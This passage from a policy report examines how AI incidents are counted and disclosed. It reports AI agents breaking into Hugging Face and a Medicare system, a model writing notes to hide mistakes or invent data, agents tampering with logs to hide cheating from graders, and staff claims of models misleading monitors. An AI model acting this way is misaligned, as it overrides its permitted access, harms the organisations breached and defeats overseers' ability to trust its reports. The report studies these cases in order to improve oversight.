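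The share of incidents that are reported probably changed in 2026. OpenAI searched its old logs after the Hugging Face breach and has notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known if OpenAI hadn't emailed the agency. A count by date of disclosure would show a surge in 2026 partly because of OpenAI's search. Journalists are also more likely to cover a minor failure in a year when AI break-ins are front-page news.

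The entries vary widely in seriousness. The AI Incident Database has one entry for a phishing campaign, allegedly using AI, that sent more than 270,000 fraudulent emails, and another for a consultants' report that allegedly cited works that don't exist. Both count equally towards the total. The OECD's monitor separates incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, where it plausibly could. But it classified a news story about OpenAI closing a safety team as a hazard (*OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, 2026). A reorganisation may well matter for safety, but a count that combines it with product malfunctions is a poor measure of how often products malfunction.

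Developers' own counts also don't show how common abuse is. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusers since February 2024. This could mean that abuse was common or that OpenAI was good at finding it. Readers can't tell which without knowing how many accounts the company examined and how many abusers it missed.

OpenAI gave a more useful figure in September because it was a rate. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that the model sometimes instructed itself, in notes for later steps of its work, to hide mistakes or invent missing data. About 2% of the model's internal summaries contained such notes, according to Free Press Journal, and the share was much smaller for GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model. However, the rate covers only one kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knew to look for, and even a low rate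 can produce many cases if a model writes millions of summaries.

In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and others expect unauthorised access and similar incidents to become more frequent and consequential as capabilities improve. The 2026 break-ins make that plausible, especially the claim about consequences. Testing the claim about frequency would require developers to publish the number of agent runs, the permissions those agents had and the share of runs that someone checked.

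### Staff warnings about unreleased models

Some evidence about unreleased models comes only from the people who work with them. In November 2026, Axios reported concerns at Anthropic and OpenAI, citing more than two dozen sources. IBTimes UK relays the sources' claims that some internal models concealed how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. The sources also told Axios that the systems had become difficult, and at times impossible, to control in tests.

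Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some sources thought the problem was fixable while others wanted training to stop. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that several also feared that executives would put profit before safety and had lost touch with the severity of the risks.

Neither company denied the account in the replies that IBTimes UK quotes. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. These replies could reflect serious internal problems or ordinary caution.

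The account has two dozen sources, too many to dismiss as the complaints of one disgruntled employee, and they had access that outsiders lack. But the two companies employ thousands of people, and the most worried are probably the most willing to talk to a reporter. The account also doesn't establish how many of the sources had seen the behaviour themselves.

Staff had given their names to more general warnings in September. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, as saying that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with him. Because both are named, their statements are more credible evidence of what people at Anthropic believe. But Coxon was describing colleagues' fears about the future, whereas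 the anonymous sources made claims about existing models, which someone with access could check.

OpenAI's evidence supports part of the anonymous account. In its technical report on Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that agents had sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. The models were "highly explicit" about these attempts in their written reasoning, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The sources in November described worse behavior. They may have been talking about newer models, or they may have exaggerated, and nobody outside the companies can settle this without test results for those models.

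### What disclosure at release would miss

A rule that required safety documents only at public release would not have covered the model that drove the Hugging Face breach. On 21 July, OpenAI called it a more capable pre-release model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but in August OpenAI wrote that the model was a prototype it had never intended to release. If the duty to report depends on plans for release, a developer can avoid reporting by changing those plans.

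Companies may also release fewer of their strongest models. Business Today describes one approach under consideration, in which companies would offer advanced abilities only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. This would reduce the number of people who could misuse a model, but also the number of outsiders who could notice its faults. A release-based rule would then cover less of what the most capable models do, while companies kept using them internally.

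Waiting for a model release can delay reports that a company intends to publish. OpenAI admitted in September that it had often saved up findings on misalignment or put them in the system cards of new models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. With GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI discovered the notes about hiding mistakes on 9 July, the day of the model's public launch, so the card prepared for that launch was unlikely to include them. The public learned of them 69 days later.

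If OpenAI's later target of 12 business days had applied in May and someone had flagged the first signs of trouble, OpenAI would have had to publish by 11 June, counting from 26 May. That was eight days before the Medicare breach and a month before agents broke into Hugging Face. A warning might have led OpenAI to tighten its test environment, or Hugging Face to search for stolen credentials. It might also have changed nothing, since OpenAI's incident response leaders still hadn't grasped the significance of the message board in early July.

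Requiring developers to publish every internal failure could overwhelm readers. Tests are meant to provoke bad behaviour, and if 2% of a model's summaries contain a misleading note, there would soon be too many individual reports to read. Early publication could also point attackers to unfixed flaws. A narrower rule could require developers to promptly and privately notify an organisation whenever a model gains unauthorised access to its systems, and to publish an account once the organisation has fixed the flaw. For all other failures, developers could regularly publish rates. The private notice would also have to reach someone who can act on it. Services Australia's security team, for example, did not see OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours.
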